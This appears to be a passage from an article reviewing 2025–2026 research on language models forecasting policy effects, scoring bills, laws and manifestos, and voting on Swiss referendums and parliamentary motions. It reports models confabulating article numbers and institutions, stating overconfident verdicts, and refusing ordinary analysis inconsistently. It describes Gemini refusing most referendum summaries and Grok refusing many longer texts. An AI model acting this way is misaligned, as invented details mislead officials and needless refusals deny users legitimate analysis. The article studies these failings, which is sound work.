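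The 2026 models exaggerated much less when Vivalt asked them for effects directly. For the three newest models, the lines relating forecasts to results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would mean no systematic exaggeration. The improvement could be due to the newer models, the more direct question, or both. Bickley notes that in the GPT-4 study, combining model and human forecasts worked better than using either alone, which is relevant to officials who also have access to experts.

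Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something, whereas many policies try to change what people do. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared model predictions with official vaccination records for two trials that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. GPT-4o and four smaller open models each estimated every participant's probability of getting vaccinated.

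The researchers also trained versions of the open models further, some on 87,680 records of related trials and surveys, some on a pilot sample containing a fifth of the trial itself, and some on both. They then tested these versions on participants whose outcomes the models had not seen.

In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination among trial participants by 4.7 percentage points. The four models trained only on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and -5 points. Without pilot data, some models' predictions of the vaccination rate itself were also off by as much as 75 points.

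Training on the pilot mostly corrected the models' predictions of the rates but did not enable them to predict the effect of the payment. The pilot happened to show a payment effect of only 1.6 points, and the models trained on it alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points. Their typical error across the five Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points. A forecast of no effect for any treatment had an error of 2.3 points, equal to the lowest of theirs.

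A model can closely predict the rate in each group of a trial and still miss the effect of the policy. Suppose 70% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 75% with one. A model that predicts 72% for both groups is within three percentage points on each rate, but it misses the five-point increase that the trial was meant to detect. An official who judges a simulation by whether its numbers look realistic could overlook this error.

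The vaccination study covers two trials, too few to overturn the results from 36 papers. It doesn't prove that the models learned nothing about the treatments, because chance alone could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points in the Swedish comparison and 14.3 in the Ghanaian one. Neither trial could therefore distinguish a good forecaster from a useless one. The models were also older than those in the November test, and most were much smaller.

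But an official usually has one proposal to judge, and an average over many trials can hide large errors. In Vivalt's test, too, a few papers with very large errors account for much of the total error. Accuracy may also vary with a study's topic and location. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 choose between possible outcomes of published experiments. According to a summary in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender and studies outside Western countries.

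### Forecasts of general events

The best AI systems now predict real-world outcomes about as well as expert human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. ForecastBench takes its questions from data series, such as economic statistics, and from prediction platforms.

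The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had seen. Both objections are sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer.

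Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old human baseline by paying professionals to forecast alongside the AI systems each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual system in the summer 2026 results.

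These results are weaker evidence about policy forecasting than they seem. Once the year is over, anyone can look up whether bus use in a city rose, but how much free fares would raise it is a treatment effect, which nobody can simply look up. Many of the leading systems also search the news, and recent news is more useful for predicting whether bus use will rise than for estimating the effect of free fares.

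### Confidence in a verdict

An official may want a model to judge a draft policy, for example on whether it covers its costs, instead of forecasting its results. The official can also ask how confident the model is, but in older tests this was a poor guide to whether the model was right. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 usually stated 90 to 100% confidence in their judgments but were right far less often.

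Newer models do better, and results also depend on the prompt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten leading models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources. One prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. The prompt lowered the accuracy of the older models but not the newer ones.

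For the bus draft, an official could ask the model to argue that the parking charges cover the 12 million euros, then argue that they do not, and then give a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt takes almost no effort to try, though it might help less with budgets than with news summaries.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summaries. They point out that on a new task, a judge can still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become useless. One remedy is to learn a correction from past cases. If a judge is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, the user reads its 90% as 70%. A common form of correction did harm in 34% of cases when carried over from another task. A simpler one, based on 16 examples from the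 new task, did harm in 9%.

Twelve of those 13 judges were small models, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest models. An agency could still use the same approach on a few dozen of its own past drafts where it already knows whether the budget added up.

Calibration also varies with the difficulty of the task. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose a model by. Two models did better than the human tester on a score that combines accuracy and calibration.

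Whether a proposal is good overall has no correct answer, unlike the questions used in all of these tests. A score of 8 out of 10 isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in this sense. A model's explanation of its verdict doesn't solve the problem, because models sometimes invent reasons when they judge unfamiliar bills.

### From a trial to a national policy

A model can correctly forecast the result of a trial and still be wrong about what the policy will do at full scale. Suppose it correctly predicts that coaching will help 1,000 job seekers in a trial find work. Some of them may get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got, and the trial won't show this if those applicants are outside it. If the government then coaches every job seeker in the country, much of the gain may disappear, because coaching doesn't create vacancies.

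The organisation that runs a trial may also deliver the programme better than the one that would run the policy. Researchers often choose willing partners and check that people receive what the plan promises. A national free-bus scheme would depend on hundreds of operators, some short of drivers. Parliament might fund only half of it, or the next government might end it after a year. A forecast made from a trial plan doesn't include these risks, though an official can ask a model about each of them.

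A forecast of a policy's effect also doesn't show how much that effect is worth. Vivalt's ranking of interventions by forecast effect leaves out costs and treats a change of one standard deviation in any outcome as equally valuable. A programme forecast to raise test scores by 0.10 standard deviations would rank below one forecast to reduce sugary drink purchases by 0.12, even if it cost a tenth as much and parents cared far more about test scores.

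The choice of interventions also depends on the official's attitude to risk. An official who can fund the top tenth of interventions might rank them by their average forecast, or by the optimistic end of each forecast interval in the hope of finding an exceptional success. Switching from the first rule to the second replaces 21 to 40% of the selection, depending on the model. The official has to decide how much failure is acceptable, even though the model can produce both lists.

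Asking a model to answer for the public is a doubtful way to settle such questions. In the Pew Research Center study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

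## Bills explained and scored by models

Legislators often have to judge a bill before anyone has tried the policy or forecast its effects. In many parliaments, they receive an official statement of the reasons for the bill. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested whether language models could work out those reasons from the bill alone.

They took 15 Romanian bills on subjects such as labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, and gave each model a description of what the bill would change, article by article. The prompt told the model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely official statement, with legal, social, economic and administrative reasons. Six models did this five times per bill, which produced 450 statements. A model judge then compared each statement with the real one and gave it three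 scores from 1 to 5:

| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Agreement on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The three models from Anthropic and OpenAI did clearly better than Meta's three Llama models. Size mattered little among the Llama models. Llama 3.3 is almost nine times as large as Llama 3.1, but its closeness score was only 0.09 higher.

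The scores also have weaknesses. The judge never gave less than 3, so it used only the top half of the scale, and it gave Llama 3.3 exactly 4 for its arguments 97% of the time. Longer statements also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.56. The three leading models wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters per statement, and the Llama models wrote about 3,000. Longer statements may have covered more of the real reasons, or the judge may have been biased towards length. The study has no human grades, which would have helped to separate these explanations even if they covered only a few dozen statements.

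The most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a statement is the gap between Claude Haiku's scores for arguments and facts. It usually found the right kinds of argument but filled them in with made-up article numbers, wrong dates and institutions that don't exist. A legislator can judge an argument by reading it, but has to look up an article number to find out it is wrong. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because readers are less likely to check a statement that looks professional.

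### Familiar and unfamiliar bills

The models came closest to the official reasons on bills that put European Union directives into national law or changed procedures, averaging 4.53 for closeness. They did worst on politically unusual bills, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, which averaged 3.93. Each of the two invented bills below matches one of these kinds.

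Suppose a Romanian bill extends paternity leave from five working days to ten because an EU directive requires it. The directive opens with a long list of reasons for the rule, and the other member states must bring their laws into line with it too. The model's training data therefore probably contains many versions of the same argument, which is that fathers who take leave early do more of the childcare later, mothers return to work sooner, and the country avoids legal action by the European Commission. Even if the data doesn't include the Romanian bill's explanatory statement, the model can write something very similar.

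Suppose a bill gives 4 million lei to a named monastery. The model may write that the money will protect national heritage, attract tourists and support the monks' work with the poor, which could be said of almost any monastery. The official statement might say that a storm destroyed the roof in March and the insurer refused to pay. The bill doesn't mention the storm, and perhaps only a local newspaper reported it, so the model is unlikely to know about it. The model may still cite a made-up heritage law by number and invent a figure for annual visitors. Producing plausible reasons or facts without a basis for them is called confabulation.

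Lucau and Voicu's explanation, that models do well where their training data covers similar cases, is plausible, but the closeness scores don't test it directly. A low score shows that a model's reasons differed from the official ones, which could be because the model invented something or because it found a good reason that the government left out. The official statement may also not give the real motive, since a government that funds a monastery to win votes is unlikely to say so. With only 15 bills, the study has few examples of either kind.

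The prompt probably also encouraged the model to invent reasons, because it asked for four kinds whether or not the bill gave any. An official could ask the model to mark which reasons come from the bill and which are guesses, but the study didn't test this, so it's unclear how much it would help.

The paper also argues that ignorance of context is a bigger risk for legislators than a model's political lean. It didn't measure lean on these bills, so it can't show which risk is bigger.

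A model would get a perfect score on this test by reproducing the government's case for each bill. This ability is useful for drafting, and perhaps for an opposition member who wants to anticipate the minister's arguments. But every bill in the set, good or bad, came with an official case in its favour, so the test gives no evidence on whether models can recognise a bad bill.

### Checking claims against a policy report

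One way to catch invented details is to check each claim against a source. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (2026), Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND tested how well models do this. They built a set of claims about policy reports and had AI systems sort them into six categories of truthfulness. The systems' overall accuracy was between 48 and 54%.

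Random guessing among six categories would be right about 17% of the time. The systems did much better than that, but they still put about half the claims in the wrong category.

The finer categories make the task harder but more like real policy work. Suppose a report says that bus trips rose 20% in the year after a city ended fares. The claim that trips rose 30% is partly wrong, because it has the direction right but the size wrong. The claim that free fares caused the rise is an inference that the report may or may not support. The claim that passengers were happier might be true, but the report doesn't mention it. A reader who can only answer "true" or "false" has to force these claims into categories that don't fit.

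Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally. If a model calls a slightly inaccurate claim false, the official loses a few minutes checking it, but if the model accepts a claim that has no support in the report, an invented figure may end up in a briefing for a minister. Two systems with 50% accuracy could differ greatly in how often they accept unsupported claims.

Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried using AI to write the test claims, but the systems struggled to produce complex ones, and people had to correct much of the output. The researchers recommend trying newer reasoning models and better ways of supplying context. The 48 to 54% result applies to basic set-ups, so it may understate what a well-designed tool can do.

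Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar test on more than 6,000 political claims. Fifteen models predicted which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given each claim. They struggled too, but did better when given well-chosen evidence, just as the judges in *PolicyLLM* did well when given a reference answer. An official who wants a model to check a statement about the monastery should therefore supply the heritage law and the visitor statistics instead of relying on the model's training.

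### AI laws scored from 0 to 100

Carvão and colleagues used models to score laws and other policies on artificial intelligence against a rubric covering five areas: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each area has six or seven weighted items, 31 in total. A score of 0 means the policy doesn't address the item, 25 means a weak or symbolic mention, 50 means moderate coverage, 75 means strong and detailed provisions, and 100 means a central focus with enforceable duties.

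Six commercial models scored five policies this way, including the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest online platforms. The researchers compared the results with a reference score of their own:

| Scorer | Antitrust | Industrial policy | Civil and human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.31 | 39.24 | 46.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.75 | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 4.17 | 33.33 |
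| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 2.5 | 53.75 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 100 | 0 | 60.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 77.5 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.75 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The paper concludes that commercial models "flatten" policies, meaning that they identify a law's main subject but miss the rest. Whether this conclusion is right depends on what the reference measures.

The reference comes from an embedding model, a program that turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers cut each law into passages of 200 words, measured how similar each passage was to the description of a rubric item, and kept the highest similarity as the score for that item. For the Digital Markets Act, the antitrust items came out as follows:

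| Antitrust item | Weight | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration and dominance | 30% | 50.90 |
| Scrutiny of mergers | 20% | 46.04 |
| Capacity to enforce competition law | 20% | 46.76 |
| Interoperability and open standards | 15% | 56.29 |
| Data access and mandatory sharing | 10% | 54.04 |
| Exclusionary conduct | 5% | 52.55 |

The weighted sum of the scores is 50.31. No lawyer or competition economist scored the act. The researchers interviewed 24 experts about the design of the rubric, but the experts found its weights too abstract to criticise as numbers.

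Similarity in meaning is a poor measure of what a law does. The paper warns that the method doesn't distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and exempting someone from it. A bill that exempted AI companies from merger review could therefore score as high on mergers as one that made the review stricter.

The reference also gives all 91 policies a substantial score in every area, never below 29 or above 68. The ten competition laws average 39.0 on industrial policy, so the Digital Markets Act's 39.24 is typical of a competition law and doesn't show that the act contains any industrial policy. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, scores 41.15 on antitrust and 40.71 on national security. All six commercial models gave Colorado's AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, 0 on antitrust, but the reference gives it 53.83, higher than eight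 of the ten competition laws.

The scores can also differ for what appears to be the same law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, is in the set twice, once under industrial policy and once under safety. Its safety score is 43.87 in one entry and 55.28 in the other, perhaps because the researchers used different parts of the text. That difference is slightly larger than the 11 points between antitrust and industrial policy for the Digital Markets Act.

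Carvão and colleagues say that their reference captures the act's secondary provisions on interoperability, data access and market structure, which the commercial models miss. But their rubric counts all three towards antitrust, so these provisions can't explain why the reference gives the act a higher score for industrial policy. The commercial models also found more than one subject in the act, giving it between 29 and 60 for civil and human rights.

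The commercial models' scores may still be wrong. An area score of 100 requires 100 on every item, so Gemini and Grok must have given the Digital Markets Act 100 for scrutiny of mergers. That looks too high, because the act makes the largest platforms inform the European Commission of planned mergers but doesn't create a new system for reviewing them. The scores near 0 for industrial policy look more reasonable, since that part of the rubric covers things like training workers, funding research and building chip factories. Competition lawyers could check these scores by rating the act themselves without seeing the models' answers.

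The commercial models may also have received only a fraction of the act. The prompt had room for 35,000 characters, and the act is several times longer. If the researchers kept the beginning, the models were given part of the introductory reasons and none of the binding articles. The models could have filled the gap from their training data, because the act is famous. A model that scores a new and obscure bill from its first 35,000 characters would have to guess at the rest. An official should check that the whole document fits in the prompt before relying on any score.

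For all five policies, each of the six models gave its highest score to the same area as the reference did. The scores themselves varied much more. For the AI section of the American defence act for 2026, DeepSeek gave national security a score of 38.75 and Gemini gave it 71.25. On the rubric's scale, the first score means less than moderate coverage and the second means nearly strong, detailed provisions. An official could use any of these models to sort AI bills by main subject, but shouldn't compare scores from different models.

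The paper says its reference method's distributed scores don't make that method superior. It recommends commercial models for exploring a policy and the reference method for formal scoring. The first recommendation is sensible, but the second would need evidence that the reference method's scores match the judgments of people who know the laws. The project's public prototype uses commercial models for scoring.

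### Placing manifestos on a scale

Models are much better at placing party manifestos on policy scales. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues had models read each manifesto, summarise what it said about each of six issues, including economic policy, immigration and the environment, and then score the party's position. The models' scores typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys of experts, about as strongly as two separate expert surveys would be expected to correlate with each other. When the researchers repeated the process three months later, the new scores correlated above 0.95 with the old ones.

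These correlations aren't directly comparable with the Romanian closeness scores or the rubric scores, and the task is easier than judging a bill. But they are based on real expert judgments, which the other two tests lack.

Language models can rate party manifestos accurately mainly because the evidence is in the text. If a party wants lower taxes, its manifesto usually says so. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, rate 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos and averaged the ratings for each manifesto. The averages correlated with expert coding at 0.977 on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. The average correlation with expert ratings was only 0.63 when the same model rated the state of democracy in 171 countries, given just the country's name, the year and the question.

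The text of a bill shows what it would change, but often leaves out the reasons for it and its likely effects. Judging the bill requires all of this information, so the model has to draw on memory or guess to fill in what is missing.

The British manifestos are also long, at about a thousand sentences each, so a few misread sentences hardly affect the average. But if a model misreads the only article of a bill that specifies who pays, there are no other ratings to offset the mistake.

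A high correlation can hide a consistent error, as with GPT-4's exaggerated forecasts of survey experiments. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election on the environment and the climate. For the 25 parties with matching expert scores, the models ranked the parties much as the experts did (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86). But on a scale from 0 to 5, the models scored the parties as greener than the experts did, by an average of 0.74 points on the environment and 0.83 points on the climate.

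Corti and Siraj think this is mainly the gap between what parties promise and what they do, since manifestos are written to win votes and experts also consider a party's record. Some of the gap must also come from the models or the way the researchers used them, because the three models scored the same sentences, yet on the environment Claude was 0.48 points above the experts and the other two were 0.87 above. GPT-4o, for instance, treated only about 4% of all sentences as relevant, while Claude and Gemini treated about a quarter that way.

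An error of this kind does little harm when the aim is to rank parties, which differ so much that their order is fairly easy to find. On the environment, Spain's Vox scored 0.20 and most green and left-wing parties scored between 4.2 and 4.7. Four transport proposals from the same city department would be much closer together. The prompt also included each party's name, with an instruction to ignore it, so some of the agreement may come from information about the parties in the models' training data.

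People also have less to disagree about when they describe a position than when they judge it. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax can agree that a manifesto promises one.

A position is harder to describe when the writers have a reason to hide it. Benoit and colleagues found that models agreed less with experts on decentralisation (how much power to give to regions), and attribute this to parties leaving unpopular positions out of their manifestos. The experts could presumably draw on other knowledge of the parties. Drafters of bills have the same reason to leave things out, and a new bill may have no record that a model could have learned from.

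## Swiss referendums put to nine models

A model judge may favour proposals from one side of politics. Researchers usually check for this with political questionnaires, on which most language models score left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether the same lean appears when models vote on real proposals.

Swiss voters decide on federal proposals up to four times a year. Before each vote they receive an official booklet with a summary, background, arguments on both sides and the government's recommendation. The parties publish recommendations too, so a researcher can compare them with a model's votes to see which party the model sides with.

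### The two tests

The questionnaire comes from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. One question is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the possible answers are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no". Barmettler compared how 66 models and 184 members of parliament answered 67 such questions. From left to right, the members' parties are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the Liberals and the Swiss People's Party.

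For the second test, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official texts for 48 federal votes from March 2021 to March 2026. The models received each text in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths: the summary alone, the summary with background, and the full text with arguments for and against. They had to answer yes or no without explanation. The main results use the German summaries and exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to answer 98% of the time.

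### From the left to the centre

On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the two left-wing parties and least with the Swiss People's Party. The correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged -0.77, where -1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre.

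All eight models shifted in the same direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the tests. But each correlation covers only six parties, and none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant. The result shows that the left-wing pattern disappeared, but it is much weaker evidence that the models leaned right.

The answer scales also differ. On the questionnaire, the four answers count as 100, 75, 25 and 0, and the score depends on the squared difference between two answers. If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician "rather no", their agreement is 1 - (50/100)² = 0.75, or 75%. On a referendum, a yes and a no count as 0% agreement. This difference in scales makes the overall drop in agreement hard to interpret, including the 37-point drop for the Social Democrats. It is a less convincing explanation for why a different party came first.

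The models' lean on the questionnaire was also fairly mild. On a map of parliament based on the members' answers, the average model was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. In four of the six parties, members differed more from one another on the left-right axis than the models did. An official who asks models from three companies is therefore unlikely to get three independent political views.

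Barmettler's preferred explanation for the shift is that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when they see a specific policy with its costs. This doesn't fit the study's design well, because a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already a specific policy, and the questionnaire prompts, unlike the referendum summaries, included arguments on both sides. A better test would put the same proposals to the models in both formats.

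### Remembered results

GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome on 47 of the 48 proposals (97.9%), and Claude Opus 4.6's matched on 46. These models may have relied on memorized results, since their training data probably includes news reports about the votes and each prompt included the title and date of the vote.

The close votes make this more likely. In 13 of the 48 votes, the winning side got 55% or less. GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched 12 of these, while the other six models matched between 5 and 9. A summary of a proposal contains little that would reveal which side won such a close vote.

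Barmettler looked for signs that models had memorized results by comparing how often each matched the outcomes of votes held before and after its release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier outcomes and 6 of the 8 later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 5 of 8. These samples are too small to rule out a large effect of memorization, and neither model was especially good at matching outcomes. GPT-5.4 came out too late for this check to be useful.

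Perfect memory of the outcomes could explain the shift towards the centre, though the paper argues that it couldn't. A model that repeats the outcomes will agree with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and Swiss centre parties are usually on the winning side.

DeepSeek V3.2 provides better evidence of a centrist lean. It followed the Centre's recommendation on 88% of votes but matched only 70% of the outcomes, so it wasn't just repeating results. It also followed the government's recommendation on 89% of votes. Barmettler takes this as a sign of centrism rather than deference to authority, but either would produce almost the same votes.

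Votes express preferences, as the Chilean citizens' choices did, so matching every referendum outcome would not show that a model judges policies well.

### The models that voted No

Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%). Neither model's votes seemed to depend much on a proposal's political side. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative one. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively. With only 17 conservative proposals, the study could have missed a modest political lean.

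This tendency also affects the comparison with parties. A model that always votes No matches each party's recommendation as often as that party recommends No. Left-wing parties more often recommend Yes to proposals for change, so such a model would look less left-wing even though its votes don't depend on what the proposals contain.

The figures in the paper imply that voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals. A judge that always voted No would have matched 54% of the outcomes, not far below Grok's 60%.

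Barmettler calls the behaviour of these two models aversion to change, which is plausible, but the models may also have been biased towards the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated such effects by asking ten recent models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent ways, with yes and no in different orders and with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed.

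Question format can also change how models judge documents. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a small Mistral model judged clauses in German contracts. It called 22% of them void when choosing between "valid" and "void", but answered No 69% of the time when asked whether the clause was valid, yes or no. The model is older than the one in the Swiss test, and judging contract clauses is a different task from voting on referendums, but an effect this large could explain many of Mistral's No votes.

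A tester can look for a preference for inaction by changing what happens if nobody acts. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, did this with 218 moral dilemmas. The bus proposal could be tested with these two questions:

- Fares will stay in place unless the council acts. Should the council abolish them?
- Fares will end in January unless the council acts. Should the council stop this?

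A judge asked whether buses should be free, and then whether they should charge fares, should answer yes to one question and no to the other. If it answers no to both, it has recommended fares in one case and free buses in the other. In the study, Gemma 3 12B answered no to both questions in 55% of dilemmas, GPT-4o mini in 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. The researchers had selected dilemmas likely to produce this effect, so the rates for ordinary proposals may be lower.

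Two No answers could still reflect a bias towards the word "No". An official can reduce this problem by having the model write its recommendation as free text and a second model record the verdict. When Huang did this, the verdicts correlated closely with the first model's numerical ratings of the same options (0.87 for the median configuration).

The tendency may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 strongly favoured inaction and the answer "no", while the version without chatbot training did not. If chatbot training is the cause, newer models may have the tendency too, because developers also train them to be chatbots.

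Adding the arguments for and against changed little for most models. Each gave the same answer at all three text lengths on 81 to 96% of votes. Grok changed the most. Its share of Yes answers rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full text. That rise depends on only seven changed answers among the 36 votes it answered, but it suggests that a short summary is a poor basis for a verdict.

### The same vote in four languages

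The language of the text mattered much more for some models than for others:

| Model | Same answer in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
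| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Llama approved nearly every proposal when asked in Italian and about half in French. Mistral approved 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% covers only about 28 votes. Counting those refusals as No votes would lower the figure to 48%, still far above the German result.

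This makes it hard to say that Mistral prefers the status quo, since such a preference should persist in translation. Grok's share of Yes votes stayed low across languages, so aversion to change is a more likely explanation for Grok's votes than for Mistral's.

DeepSeek's answers differed between languages on 19% of the votes, but its approval rates differed by at most 6 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. High consistency can also be misleading. Much of Grok's 83% consistency comes from voting No almost every time. GPT-5.4 and Claude may have recalled the same outcome in every language, which they couldn't do for a new proposal.

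French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters often disagree, but Barmettler found no sign that models had picked up these differences along with the languages. The gap between a model's German and French answers didn't follow the gap between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a moderate link.

An official in a country with several languages can run the same check by submitting a draft in each language. If the verdict changes, the official shouldn't rely on any of the verdicts.

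### Refusals

Gemini's refusals also depended on how much text it received. It refused 98% of the German summaries but only 13% of the full German texts. Grok, by contrast, answered most of the summaries but refused 22 to 27% of the longer German texts and 50 to 73% of the longer French ones.

A model can defensibly refuse to say whether a policy is desirable, because the answer depends on values that the user may not share. Refusing makes less sense when an official asks whether a draft names a funding source. Gemini doesn't seem to have followed a consistent principle in either case, since it usually answered when given a longer text about the same proposal.

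Barmettler counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some of these refusals may have been explanations of what the decision depended on. For a real policy decision, such an explanation could be more useful than a yes or no.

Refusals can also distort a comparison between proposals. If a model scores 36 of 48 drafts and declines the 12 most controversial, its average score covers only the less controversial drafts. An agency should record which proposals a model refused to score, as well as how many.

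### Votes in three parliaments

In a larger study of real votes, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian motions. The models also voted on 2,480 Spanish initiatives, where they could abstain. In all three countries, they agreed most with left-wing and centre-left parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the prompt changed some votes, especially those of the smaller models, but not this pattern.

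The models were less progressive on cultural questions than these comparisons suggest. On a map based on expert ratings of the parties, they were near the Dutch centre-left on economic policy, but closer to moderate parties like the Christian Democrats on issues such as immigration and civil liberties.

The answer scale probably doesn't explain why the left-wing lean was absent in Switzerland, because Chen and colleagues used yes-or-no votes in two of their three countries and still found a lean. The choice of models could explain it. Most models in the parliamentary study were small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other two general-purpose models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Barmettler tested much newer and larger models.

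The two studies also used different kinds of proposal. A motion typically asks a government to do something, such as look into cheaper train tickets, and supporting it has few consequences. Chen and colleagues showed the models only the requested action, not the reasons for it. Most Swiss referendums would change a law or the constitution. A model might easily approve a request for cheaper tickets and reject a law that raises taxes to pay for them.

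Party votes on motions also reflect more than left and right. *A Divided House*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, found that Dutch motions mainly divide the governing parties from the opposition, while bills, amendments and budgets divide left from right more strongly. A model that approves most motions will therefore tend to agree with opposition parties that do the same. This can't explain the whole result, because the models agreed very little with Forum for Democracy, a far-right party that was in opposition throughout the period.

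Most likely, many models lean left, but the lean can disappear when a model mostly votes No, has memorized the outcome or follows a government's position. A second study of legislative votes, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models predicted European Parliament votes more accurately for left-wing and centrist groups. That is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, because a model can predict a party's vote without agreeing with it.

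### Two kinds of distortion

A political lean and a preference for the status quo can produce the same verdict on a single proposal, but a pair of opposite proposals makes them easier to tell apart. In the table below, one city is considering abolishing bus fares, and another, where buses are free, is considering introducing them.

| Judge | Abolish fares | Introduce fares |
|---|---|---|
| Leans left | Approves | Rejects |
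| Leans right | Rejects | Approves |
| Prefers the status quo | Rejects | Rejects |

A left-wing lean mainly distorts comparisons between proposals from different political sides. A model with this lean might rank free buses above a cut in parking charges even if the evidence for both is equally good. Its overall approval rate could still be 50%, so an agency wouldn't notice the lean from that figure alone.

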